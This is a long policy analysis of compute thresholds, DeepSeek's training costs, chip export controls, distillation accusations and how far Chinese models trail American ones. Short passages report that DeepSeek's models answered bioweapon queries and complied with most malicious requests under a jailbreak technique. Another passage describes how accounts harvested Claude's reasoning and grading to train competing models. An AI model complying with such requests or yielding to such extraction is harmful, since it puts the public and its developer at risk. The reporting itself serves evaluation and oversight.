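Some rules count part of this hidden compute. The European AI Act includes compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by a model, while Biden's order did not. Epoch AI estimated that generating this text for phi-4, a Microsoft model, took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget. Developers also spend compute on training and running reward models, which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning, but the usual totals leave this out.

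Better accounting would help when one company owns both the teacher and student models. It would help less when a company trains on answers from a competitor's model, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing, because the company wouldn't know how much compute the competitor had used.

Distillation has a limit that supports the case for thresholds. A student model needs a stronger teacher model to learn from, so distillation mainly spreads capabilities that already exist. If the teacher was above the threshold, regulators could have learned what it could do before anyone trained the student, but they would have had no control over the copies.

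### Reinforcement learning at low cost

Simply adding up training operations assumes that each one is equally useful, and reinforcement learning for reasoning has made this assumption much less accurate. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Epoch AI estimated that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 reason for longer before it answered.

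OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for either model, so DeepSeek provides better evidence. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training. The share is only about 4% by DeepSeek's own count of chip-hours, yet R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics competition rose about fivefold, which strengthens Epoch AI's argument.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. They reasoned that later training usually took about 1% as much compute, and that developers repeat it so often that regulators would struggle to track it. They knew that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute, but thought there was no good evidence for combining the two in one total. R1 made this advice look worse, because a small second stage of training turned an already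 public model into one that matched o1 in mathematics.

Amodei said that companies in January 2025 were spending so little on reasoning training that going from $0.1 million to $1 million could produce huge gains. He did not expect this to last, because they would raise their spending to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, which would make it much harder for a company with little compute to keep up. Epoch AI found that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

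If reasoning training becomes a large share of total compute, a threshold that includes it will cover more of the models trained this way. But if an operation spent on reasoning training still adds more capability than one spent on pre-training, a developer could stay below the threshold with a model more capable than those it was meant to cover. Nobody has published enough data to show how the gains change at that scale.

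### Computing power after training

Users can improve a trained reasoning model's answers by letting the model reason longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the European and American thresholds do not account for this. In its hypothetical example, a capability needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10²⁴ in one that compensates with longer reasoning or repeated attempts.

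*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that letting models think longer could break the whole approach of training-compute thresholds, but also notes that many techniques for doing so reached a plateau beyond which more computing power didn't help. Users also pay for the extra thinking on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that if a dangerous task takes a great deal of inference compute, people may be able to do it only in large data centers, which governments can monitor more easily.

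*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and adding a lower one, such as 10²⁴, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning. A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover R1, since training its base model, V3, took more than three times that much compute. Regulators would have to decide what counts as training for reasoning, which is harder than counting operations. The rule would also cover many weaker models.

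Tools raise a similar difficulty because they can improve a model's performance without additional training. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o3 did much better on tests when it could use them. Anthropic's Claude Code gives a model access to files and other programs, which makes it a far better coding assistant. Other companies can build such systems around an open-weight model like R1, so its developer may not know everything the model will be able to do.

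### Capability and risk

Some critics object that compute no longer predicts capability, and others that capability doesn't determine risk. Hooker (2024) made both objections in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, six months before R1. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, and that people overestimate their ability to predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

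Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, a company that develops language models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her essay for policymakers. As evidence about capability, it lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beat the older Falcon with 180 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks because training compute also depends on the amount of text, and a developer can train a small model on far more of it. The newer model may also have won because methods improved in between. That is a good argument for revising a threshold, but it doesn't show that compute was a bad guide when the older model came out.

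DeepSeek is similarly limited as evidence about capability. V3 shows that a skilled developer can come close to the frontier with less compute than lawmakers had allowed for, but DeepSeek might still have gained from having ten times as much.

The objection about risk doesn't depend on DeepSeek. Van der Geest's main example is a simple algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to look for benefit fraud. It used characteristics such as dual nationality and low income, and led officials to pursue innocent families for debts. Some families were separated and some people killed themselves. The program needed very little computing power.

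Heim and Koessler had a good answer to cases like this. They wanted compute thresholds only for general-purpose models that might cause very large-scale harm, and thought most AI rules should not depend on compute. The Dutch case shows that governments need laws on how officials use algorithms, but they could have a compute threshold as well. Van der Geest herself recommended keeping FLOP as one measure among several, alongside tests of capability and studies of a system's effects on people.

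### A first filter, and which way to move it

Defenders of thresholds reply that the largest training runs still produce the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear in those models first, even if some small models beat larger ones. The leading companies are still making their training runs larger. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if this pace continued until 2030, the largest models could be trained with about 3,000 times as much compute as today's.

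They also reply that a threshold only has to select models for further examination. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a simple but imprecise way to select models for capability tests, reporting and incident monitoring. This answers the complaint that some models above the threshold are harmless, because regulators can leave those models alone once tests show that they are. It answers the argument from DeepSeek less well, because a dangerous model below the threshold would not be selected for testing. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to miss very few dangerous models.

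Regulators can move the threshold, and Heim and Koessler gave reasons for moving it in either direction. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous capabilities need less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Regulators might raise it if tests show that models just above it are safe, or if it starts to burden many small developers.

The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose a government starts at 10²⁶ FLOP. To keep covering the same capability, it must lower the threshold to 10²⁵ after 1.7 years if efficiency improves fourfold a year. To keep covering only the largest training runs, it must raise the threshold to about 1.4 × 10²⁷ over the same period if these runs grow fivefold a year, which is roughly 145 times the lower threshold.

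Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the danger it is meant to address. If the fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as models trained with less compute gain that ability, though it would eventually cover university laboratories. If the fear is of abilities that nobody has seen before, the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the largest models, and it would have left V3 out.

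Critics and supporters of compute thresholds agree that a permanent number is a mistake. Cohere and van der Geest recommended thresholds that change as AI develops, and van der Geest would compare new models with the best ones of the day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommended a way to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

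Frequently revising thresholds can't work indefinitely if the aim is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied a stricter system in which governments would ban training above a threshold. As efficiency improved, they would have to lower the threshold and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. He thought control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. He therefore concluded that such a system would also need restrictions on research into better methods, which would go far beyond the reporting and testing that current thresholds require.

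Ball raised a different problem in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers another reason to use less compute, as export controls do for Chinese companies. The effect is probably small for most developers, who already want to save compute because it is expensive. It would be strongest for a company planning a model just above the threshold. Such a company might prefer to improve its methods and stay below, and everyone who later learned those methods would also benefit.

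### Who gets a capability first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects of cheaper training. More developers can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and each developer can reach a higher level without spending more (the performance effect). On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect is the horizontal shift of the curve and the performance effect is the vertical shift.

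Their example of the access effect is an image classifier. Training one to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. V3 did something similar for language models. Just Security, like Amodei, emphasised the performance effect.

Companies that spend the most will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, because they have the best models. A rule with a compute threshold can require them to test for these capabilities and warn the government. Other developers will then reach the same capabilities with less money, and may do so below the threshold. Pilz and colleagues therefore thought that overseeing the largest developers could address the most severe risks only "for a time", and that governments should use that time to prepare.

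If training efficiency improves fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach the same capability about 1.7 years later. DeepSeek matched much of o1's performance in about four months, partly because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new and took little compute. A company with a good base model could therefore copy the leader's advance quickly. A government that had counted on almost two years to prepare would have been badly wrong in this case.

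Open weights can shorten the wait further. Someone who downloads R1 doesn't have to train anything, so training thresholds don't apply to them. Pilz and colleagues hoped that leading companies could use their better models to build defences against dangerous ones. They were less hopeful about biotechnology, where an attacker may have a large advantage even over a defender with a better model.

### What bioweapons tests found

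In his interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei said Anthropic tests whether models will produce information about biological weapons that people can't easily find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model did "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information.

Amodei immediately added that he didn't think the models of the time were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be later that year or the next. The danger depends on whether a model knows enough to help someone make a weapon and whether it reliably refuses to do so, and his account is mainly evidence about refusals. He gave no scores and was describing a competitor's model, so the results would carry more weight if an independent laboratory had repeated them.

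The test nonetheless illustrates a problem that compute thresholds can't solve alone. Training compute doesn't show whether a developer has taught its model to refuse dangerous requests, and DeepSeek could omit such safeguards at any scale. Even careful safeguards offer limited protection in an open-weight model because users can remove them, so the model's knowledge matters more than its refusals.

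Anthropic could run its tests because DeepSeek had made its models publicly available. Governments can also test any open-weight model, however little compute its developer used, but only after its release, when people may already have copies that nobody can recall.

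## How cheap was DeepSeek's training, and did chip controls cause the savings?

Opponents of chip controls and critics of compute thresholds both rely on the claim that V3 was unusually cheap to train. If training had become far cheaper than anyone expected, chips would matter less and thresholds would miss more models. If the controls caused the savings, as Brookings argued, the controls may have helped the companies Washington wanted to slow down.

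### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure covers only the final training run. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an article for the consultancy SemiAnalysis, estimated that the company's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. Allen gave the server figure as $1.63 billion.

| Figure | What it covers | Where it comes from |
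|---|---|---|
| $0.294 million | Training R1, starting from V3 | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 each |
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run | DeepSeek's chip-hours at $2 each |
| More than $500 million | Chip purchases over the company's history | Patel and colleagues, who were "confident" of it |
| About $1 billion | 50,000 Hopper chips | Amodei's rough price for SemiAnalysis's chip count |
| About $1.6 billion | Servers | Patel and colleagues |
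| $944 million | Operating the servers | Patel and colleagues |

DeepSeek shares the servers with its parent, High-Flyer, and the two companies use them for trading, research, training and serving users. V3's final training run used only a small part of the servers' capacity. If DeepSeek had the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to it, those chips alone could have supplied V3's 2.788 million chip-hours in under 12 days.

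The larger estimates are much less certain than the table suggests. Patel and colleagues relied on anonymous sources and wrote only that they "believe" DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 Hopper chips. Their server figure also seems to have changed, since OODAloop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of their article, gave it as about $1.3 billion. Amodei's $1 billion isn't independent support because he started from the same chip count, which he said he couldn't be certain was true.

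DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour is reasonable. If the company has 50,000 chips, keeps them for four years and spends the $944 million on running them over that time, servers and operation together would cost $1.47 per chip-hour if the chips ran constantly. If they ran 70% of the time, the cost would be $2.10.

The final-run cost leaves out the work that came before. Patel and colleagues wrote that one of DeepSeek's main innovations, a way of using less memory, took a team several months to develop. They put the staff at about 150. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, annual pay alone would be $30 million, more than five times the cost of the final run. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported outside estimates of V3's full cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. Nobody outside DeepSeek has the information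 to narrow that range.

American figures may cover too much to compare directly with DeepSeek's. Just Security pointed out that American companies had never published their training costs, and that executives who speak of hundreds of millions probably include hardware, staff and research. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that "foundational model training" had cost much more than $100 million, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That is at least 18 times the $5.576 million for V3's final run, but the two figures may not cover the same things. Amodei's "few $10M's" for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better comparison because it describes training one model. If he meant $30 million, V3's final run cost a little under a fifth as much.

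DeepSeek disclosed R1's training cost in September 2025, when Nature published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The company's own version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, reports that DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. That comes to 101,000 and 41,000 chip-hours, which match the figures in its cost table.

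These figures count against a suspicion Patel and colleagues raised in January, that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's computing because the number would reveal more chips than it wanted to admit. DeepSeek says that training R1 took less than 12 days and used a quarter as many chips as training V3. Amodei had guessed at the time that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap". Nature's referees questioned the researchers about their methods, but peer review doesn't include an audit of a company's computers, so the only evidence for the cost is still DeepSeek's own account.

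The new figure was as easy to misread as the old one. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the cost of making the model as $300,000 in the line under its headline, although the article itself added about $6 million for V3.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Training gets cheaper every year, so a low cost is surprising only if it is lower than the trend predicts. Amodei's prediction amounts to this formula:

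expected saving = (yearly fall in cost)^(months between models ÷ 12) × allowance for a weaker model

He assumed that costs fall fourfold a year and that American companies had trained comparable models 9 to 12 months earlier. That gives a saving of about three- to fourfold. He then judged V3 to be worse than those models by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, meaning that it performed like an American model trained with half as much compute. Doubling the saving gives:

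4^(12 ÷ 12) × 2 = 8

Amodei thought it would be normal for V3 to cost as little as an eighth of what the American models did. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

Each of Amodei's inputs is open to doubt. The fourfold yearly rate was his guess, and a 2020 paper from his team had found only 1.68-fold a year for better algorithms alone. His allowance for V3 being weaker is one company's judgement of a competitor's model. He also seems to have counted too many months between the two models. Anthropic trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, but DeepSeek trained V3 only about two months before, and he described the American models as 7 to 10 months older. A gap of 7 to 10 months gives an expected saving of 4.5- to 6.3-fold, so V3 would be on trend only if Sonnet cost no more than $25 million to $35 million. With Amodei's eightfold saving, the limit is $45 million.

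As a separate check, Fist's testimony for the Institute for Progress (IFP) put V3's cost at about a tenth that of equivalent American models developed eight months earlier. The table shows the saving that different estimates of the trend predict over eight months. The last column doubles that saving, as Amodei did, to allow for a weaker model.

| Yearly fall | Source of the rate | Saving after 8 months | With Amodei's allowance |
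|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | Just Security | 2.0-fold | 4.0-fold |
| 4-fold | Amodei | 2.5-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 3.3-fold | 6.6-fold |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 4.6-fold | 9.3-fold |

A tenfold saving is almost exactly what Epoch AI's rate predicts. At Amodei's own rate, V3 cost half as much as expected. Without the allowance, which is hard to justify on the tests where V3 beat GPT-4o, even Epoch AI's rate explains less than half of the saving. V3 was therefore either near the trend or a few times better than it, a much smaller advance than people imagined when they compared $5.6 million with hundreds of millions.

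Just Security started from an older model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. It assumed that better algorithms halve training costs every eight months, added savings from better hardware, and used current prices for rented computing. On these assumptions, the final training run for a GPT-4-level model should have cost about $3 million by early 2025. DeepSeek spent nearly twice that on V3, though V3 was also better than the original GPT-4.

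The $3 million figure depends heavily on what GPT-4 cost to train. R1 came out 22 months after GPT-4, and if training costs halve every eight months, they fall by a factor of 6.7 over that period. A final cost of $3 million therefore implies a starting cost of about $20 million, unless hardware savings were also large. If GPT-4's final run cost $100 million, cheaper computing would have had to cut the cost by another factor of five.

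Amodei thought the new and important fact was that a Chinese company was the first to show the expected savings. If most of V3's low cost was expected from ordinary progress, a chip shortage isn't needed to explain it.

### What the H800 changed

The H800 influenced how DeepSeek trained V3. Zhao and colleagues explained that they avoided the common technique of splitting a single layer's arithmetic among several chips, because those chips must exchange results constantly and the H800's links were too slow. DeepSeek also scheduled the work so that chips could keep calculating while data travelled between them.

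But these methods mostly recovered speed that the H800 would otherwise have lost. DeepSeek used an ordinary share of each chip's peak speed, which an American company with H100s could match with less effort.

The larger saving came from doing less arithmetic. Fist cited an estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.65 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, an eleventh as much. If the Sonnet estimate is right, that difference alone would account for a tenfold difference in cost. DeepSeek would have saved just as many operations on chips with fast links.

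Chip scarcity might still have led DeepSeek to look for a model that needed so little computation. The Brookings argument covers the number of chips a company has as well as the speed of the links between them, and Liang had complained about chip bans half a year before R1. Amodei replied that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. He thought 50,000 Hopper chips were probably within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had.

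That chip count is unconfirmed, and 30,000 of the 50,000 are H20s, which are poor chips for training. Patel and colleagues said DeepSeek still had many H20s on order in January 2025, so it may have had far fewer chips when it designed V3. But the more chips it had, the less convincing the scarcity explanation becomes. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek's job advertisements promised recruits unlimited use of tens of thousands of GPUs. Companies exaggerate in such advertisements, but it would be odd for a company desperately short of chips to promise this.

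Companies with plenty of chips also found ways to save compute. Patel and colleagues noted that leading American laboratories had been training with 8-bit numbers, one of the methods V3 used to save compute, for some time. A month before R1, Google, which had no export controls pushing it towards efficiency, released Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model that was cheaper to use than R1 and beat it on the few benchmarks Google reported. Prices may not reflect costs, however, and Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to gain users.

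DeepSeek did find some methods that American companies hadn't. Its team spent months developing multi-head latent attention, which it introduced in V2 in May 2024. The method compresses what a model stores about the conversation so far, by about 93% compared with the standard design, according to Patel and colleagues. This makes the model cheaper to run, and it caught the attention of several American laboratories. Either a shortage of chips or a wish to charge less than its rivals would give a company good reason to develop such a method.

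No study has isolated the effect of the controls on efficiency. The closest evidence is a ranking by Mertens and colleagues, which placed DeepSeek last of the ten major developers for efficiency. If scarcity made companies much more efficient, DeepSeek should have been near the top. But the estimate is uncertain, and the researchers weren't studying export controls. A proper test would compare Chinese developers with others before and after October 2022, while allowing for differences in talent, money and data.

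DeepSeek's engineering has other explanations. Amodei credited its talented staff, and Allen credited what it inherited from High-Flyer. Nvidia may also have helped. In January 2026, Moolenaar told Lutnick that documents obtained by the House Select Committee on China showed Nvidia had provided technical support for a DeepSeek model (*Moolenaar*, 2026). If that support improved V3's training, some of the efficiency came from Nvidia, the American company that designed the chips.

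The best-supported conclusion is that the controls changed how DeepSeek used its chips. The evidence that they caused most of the savings is weak.

### Learning from American models

If DeepSeek trained its models on the answers of American ones, its costs were low partly because American companies had already paid for some of the work. This would also weaken the scarcity argument, because those savings would come from copying instead of invention. The accusation is old, but most of the evidence concerns models released after R1.

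OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after R1's release, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek accepts that V3 may have learned indirectly from OpenAI answers on ordinary web pages, but denies adding any to its training data on purpose.

DeepSeek separately denied to Nature's referees that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the denial was as convincing as one in any publication could be. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure it was true. But other laboratories had repeated the method, and he thought their results showed that DeepSeek probably didn't need OpenAI's examples.

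R1-Zero supports Tunstall's view. Trained without worked examples, it came close to R1 on AIME and beat it on graduate-level science by 75.8% to 71.5%, so copying could have added little in those subjects. OpenAI's o1 also showed users only its final answers, as Amodei noted, so its reasoning was not available to copy. Examples mattered more for competitive programming, where R1's Codeforces rating was 2029 and R1-Zero's was 1444, and for following instructions and general writing, where R1 was far better. If DeepSeek did use American models' outputs to train R1, they probably helped with these abilities.

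In April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. As evidence, he cited DeepSeek's own description of using external data to improve the model. External data can come from many places, so that description doesn't establish that the data came from an American model.

OpenAI and Anthropic made more detailed accusations in February 2026. According to Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI told the Select Committee that people at DeepSeek had used disguised third-party routers to get around its access restrictions. In its memo, which Just Security quoted, OpenAI said these people had also written code to collect answers automatically. It accused DeepSeek of using the answers to train R1's successor.

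Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers. Some of their prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would produce training examples for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. Anthropic gave no dates for the exchanges and did not connect them to V3 or R1.

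Even if some of the 150,000 exchanges came early enough, there were too few to explain V3. R1's training samples averaged about 5,400 tokens. At that length, the exchanges would total about 800 million tokens, or 0.005% of V3's pre-training text. They could matter much more in post-training, where they would equal almost a fifth of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for R1.

Anthropic argued from its findings that people wrongly treated the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories as proof that export controls don't work, when this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This broad conclusion also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in export controls. A year earlier, Amodei had explained V3 without taking a position on distillation. He accepted DeepSeek's description of its training and called some of its innovations "genuine and impressive". Anthropic's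 newer evidence may change the explanation of later models, but it gives little reason to revise that judgement of V3.

The American government later made the same accusation. In April 2026 White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said distillation let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models since at least late 2024, and called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reported.

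That starting date overlaps with DeepSeek's work on V3 and R1, but the agencies accused several companies in general terms, which doesn't show what went into either model. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry rejected the "unfounded accusations", and DeepSeek did not immediately respond to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times.

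Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek in 14 days of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). This is the largest known figure for DeepSeek, about 80 times the total Anthropic had reported in February, but it is the least relevant to the company's 2025 models because the exchanges came later. DeepSeek may have come to rely on distillation far more than it did when it built V3.

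### Did DeepSeek use banned chips?

DeepSeek has documented that it used H800s for V3 and R1. The Decoder reported that Nvidia confirmed these chips had arrived before their sale became illegal.

The claim that DeepSeek also had H100s remains an allegation. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had 10,000, and Allen mentioned Chinese news reports that the company had trained R1 on them. DeepSeek's paper contradicts those reports, and Nvidia described DeepSeek's advances as fully compliant with export controls. Allen warned, however, that DeepSeek would have a motive to hide any H100s, because admitting to them would mean confessing to breaking American law. His industry sources also told him that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024, well before DeepSeek trained V3, so the company could have obtained them in time.

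Using banned H100s would not explain the low cost of DeepSeek's final training run, because the H800 computes as fast and the run would need a similar number of chip-hours on either. Smuggled chips would matter more for the unpublished work before that run, since 10,000 H100s could have run many experiments. If DeepSeek had them, its success would be due less to managing without advanced chips and more to poor enforcement of the export controls.

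### Records that would settle the matter

DeepSeek could answer most of these questions by opening its records to an independent auditor:

- Logs of every training run from 2023 to January 2025, including failed ones, would show how much computing went into developing V3 and R1.
- Purchase and delivery records with chip serial numbers would show how many chips DeepSeek had, when they arrived and whether any were H100s.
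- The text and examples used in pre-training and post-training, with their sources, would show how much came from American models.

American companies also have some of the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic could give an auditor the dates of the exchanges they attribute to DeepSeek, which would show whether any took place before R1's release. Anthropic could also publish what it spent on the final training run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so others could check Amodei's claim about the trend.

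The effect of the controls on DeepSeek's inventiveness would be harder to establish. Internal design documents might show which larger or less efficient models the engineers rejected, and whether they did so for lack of chips or to save money. Even then, researchers would have to estimate what DeepSeek would have built if it could have bought all the H100s it wanted.

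## Do chip shortages still hold Chinese developers back?

In January 2025, supporters of chip controls predicted that Chinese developers would fall further behind as American companies installed newer chips. Critics predicted that Chinese companies would respond to the shortage by learning to use their chips more efficiently. By December 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly two to nine months behind the best public American ones, depending on the test, although the United States had about seven times as much computing power as China. Critics can cite the short lag, and supporters can cite the gap in computing power.

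### DeepSeek's models after R1

DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, then released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. V4 followed in April 2026, about 16 months after V3, but only as a preview. The technology investor Tunguz (2026) expected the finished version in mid-July.

Trouble with chips may explain some of the wait for R1's successor. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had tried to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After persistent technical problems, the newspaper said, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model.

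DeepSeek's researchers also wrote in their V3.2 report that the model had less knowledge of the world than leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute ("fewer total training FLOPs"), and that they planned to use more for pre-training. R1 had shown the same weakness on factual questions. The explanation is plausible because models learn most of their facts in pre-training, the stage that uses the most compute, though a company may prefer to blame its hardware rather than its methods.

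### The American government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has published two evaluations of DeepSeek models. The first, released in September 2025, compared R1, its May update and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model beat V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest, on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model that performed about as well as V3.1 cost 35% less to use on average.

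CAISI also found that the updated R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. That result probably has more to do with how DeepSeek trained its models to behave than with how many chips it had.

In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, the larger version of V4, on nine benchmarks. The table leaves out two mathematics contests on which all the models scored at least 94%.

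| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges), % | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair), % | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language), % | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| FrontierScience, % | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning), % | 79 | 63 | 46 |
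| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics), % | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

CAISI (2026) calculated the overall rating with a method that psychologists use to compare students who have taken exams of varying difficulty:

probability that a model solves a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and scales the abilities so that a 200-point increase triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro therefore multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

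CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had tested and was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 matched models only about two months old. The results differ mainly because CAISI and DeepSeek used different tests. V4 Pro did well on public science and mathematics questions, and badly on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks are not public. DeepSeek may have trained its model, deliberately or not, on material close to the public questions. The private tests may also measure skills in which V4 is weaker.

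CAISI has a political interest in the outcome. Howard Lutnick, whose department runs it, announced the first evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". But CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also published a finding in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro cost less to use than the nearest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a reversal of the result for V3.1.

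### Months behind, by other measures

Moonshot AI overtook DeepSeek as China's leading developer of open-weight models in 2026. It released Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October.

K3.1 Pro looked very close to the frontier when it appeared. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that it scored 55 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and three other leading American models scored 53. By 4 December, after new American releases, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

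In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) turned such scores into a lag using a second Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from the first public release of a proprietary model that scored at least as well to the release of the open-weight model's weights. R1's lag was 130 days, counted from OpenAI's release of a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024.

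The lag keeps growing until the next open-weight release. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By 3 December, the lag had grown to 93 days. Measured on 23 October, when customers could first use K3.1 Pro over the internet, the lag would be only 52 days.

Other researchers have used different tests. Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on its own combined capability index. *How far behind are open models?*, an online forum post, used 17 benchmarks and separated the eight with private questions from the nine with public ones. Dan Wang's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's Freedom Frequency, gave an overall judgement without a method.

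| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3 | Release of its weights | 95 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | After R1 | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | After R1 | 8–10 months |
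| CAISI, V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 6–9 months |

Most of these figures compare open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 the two comparisons were nearly the same because the best open-weight models were Chinese. Raschka found that the strongest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind K3.1 Pro.

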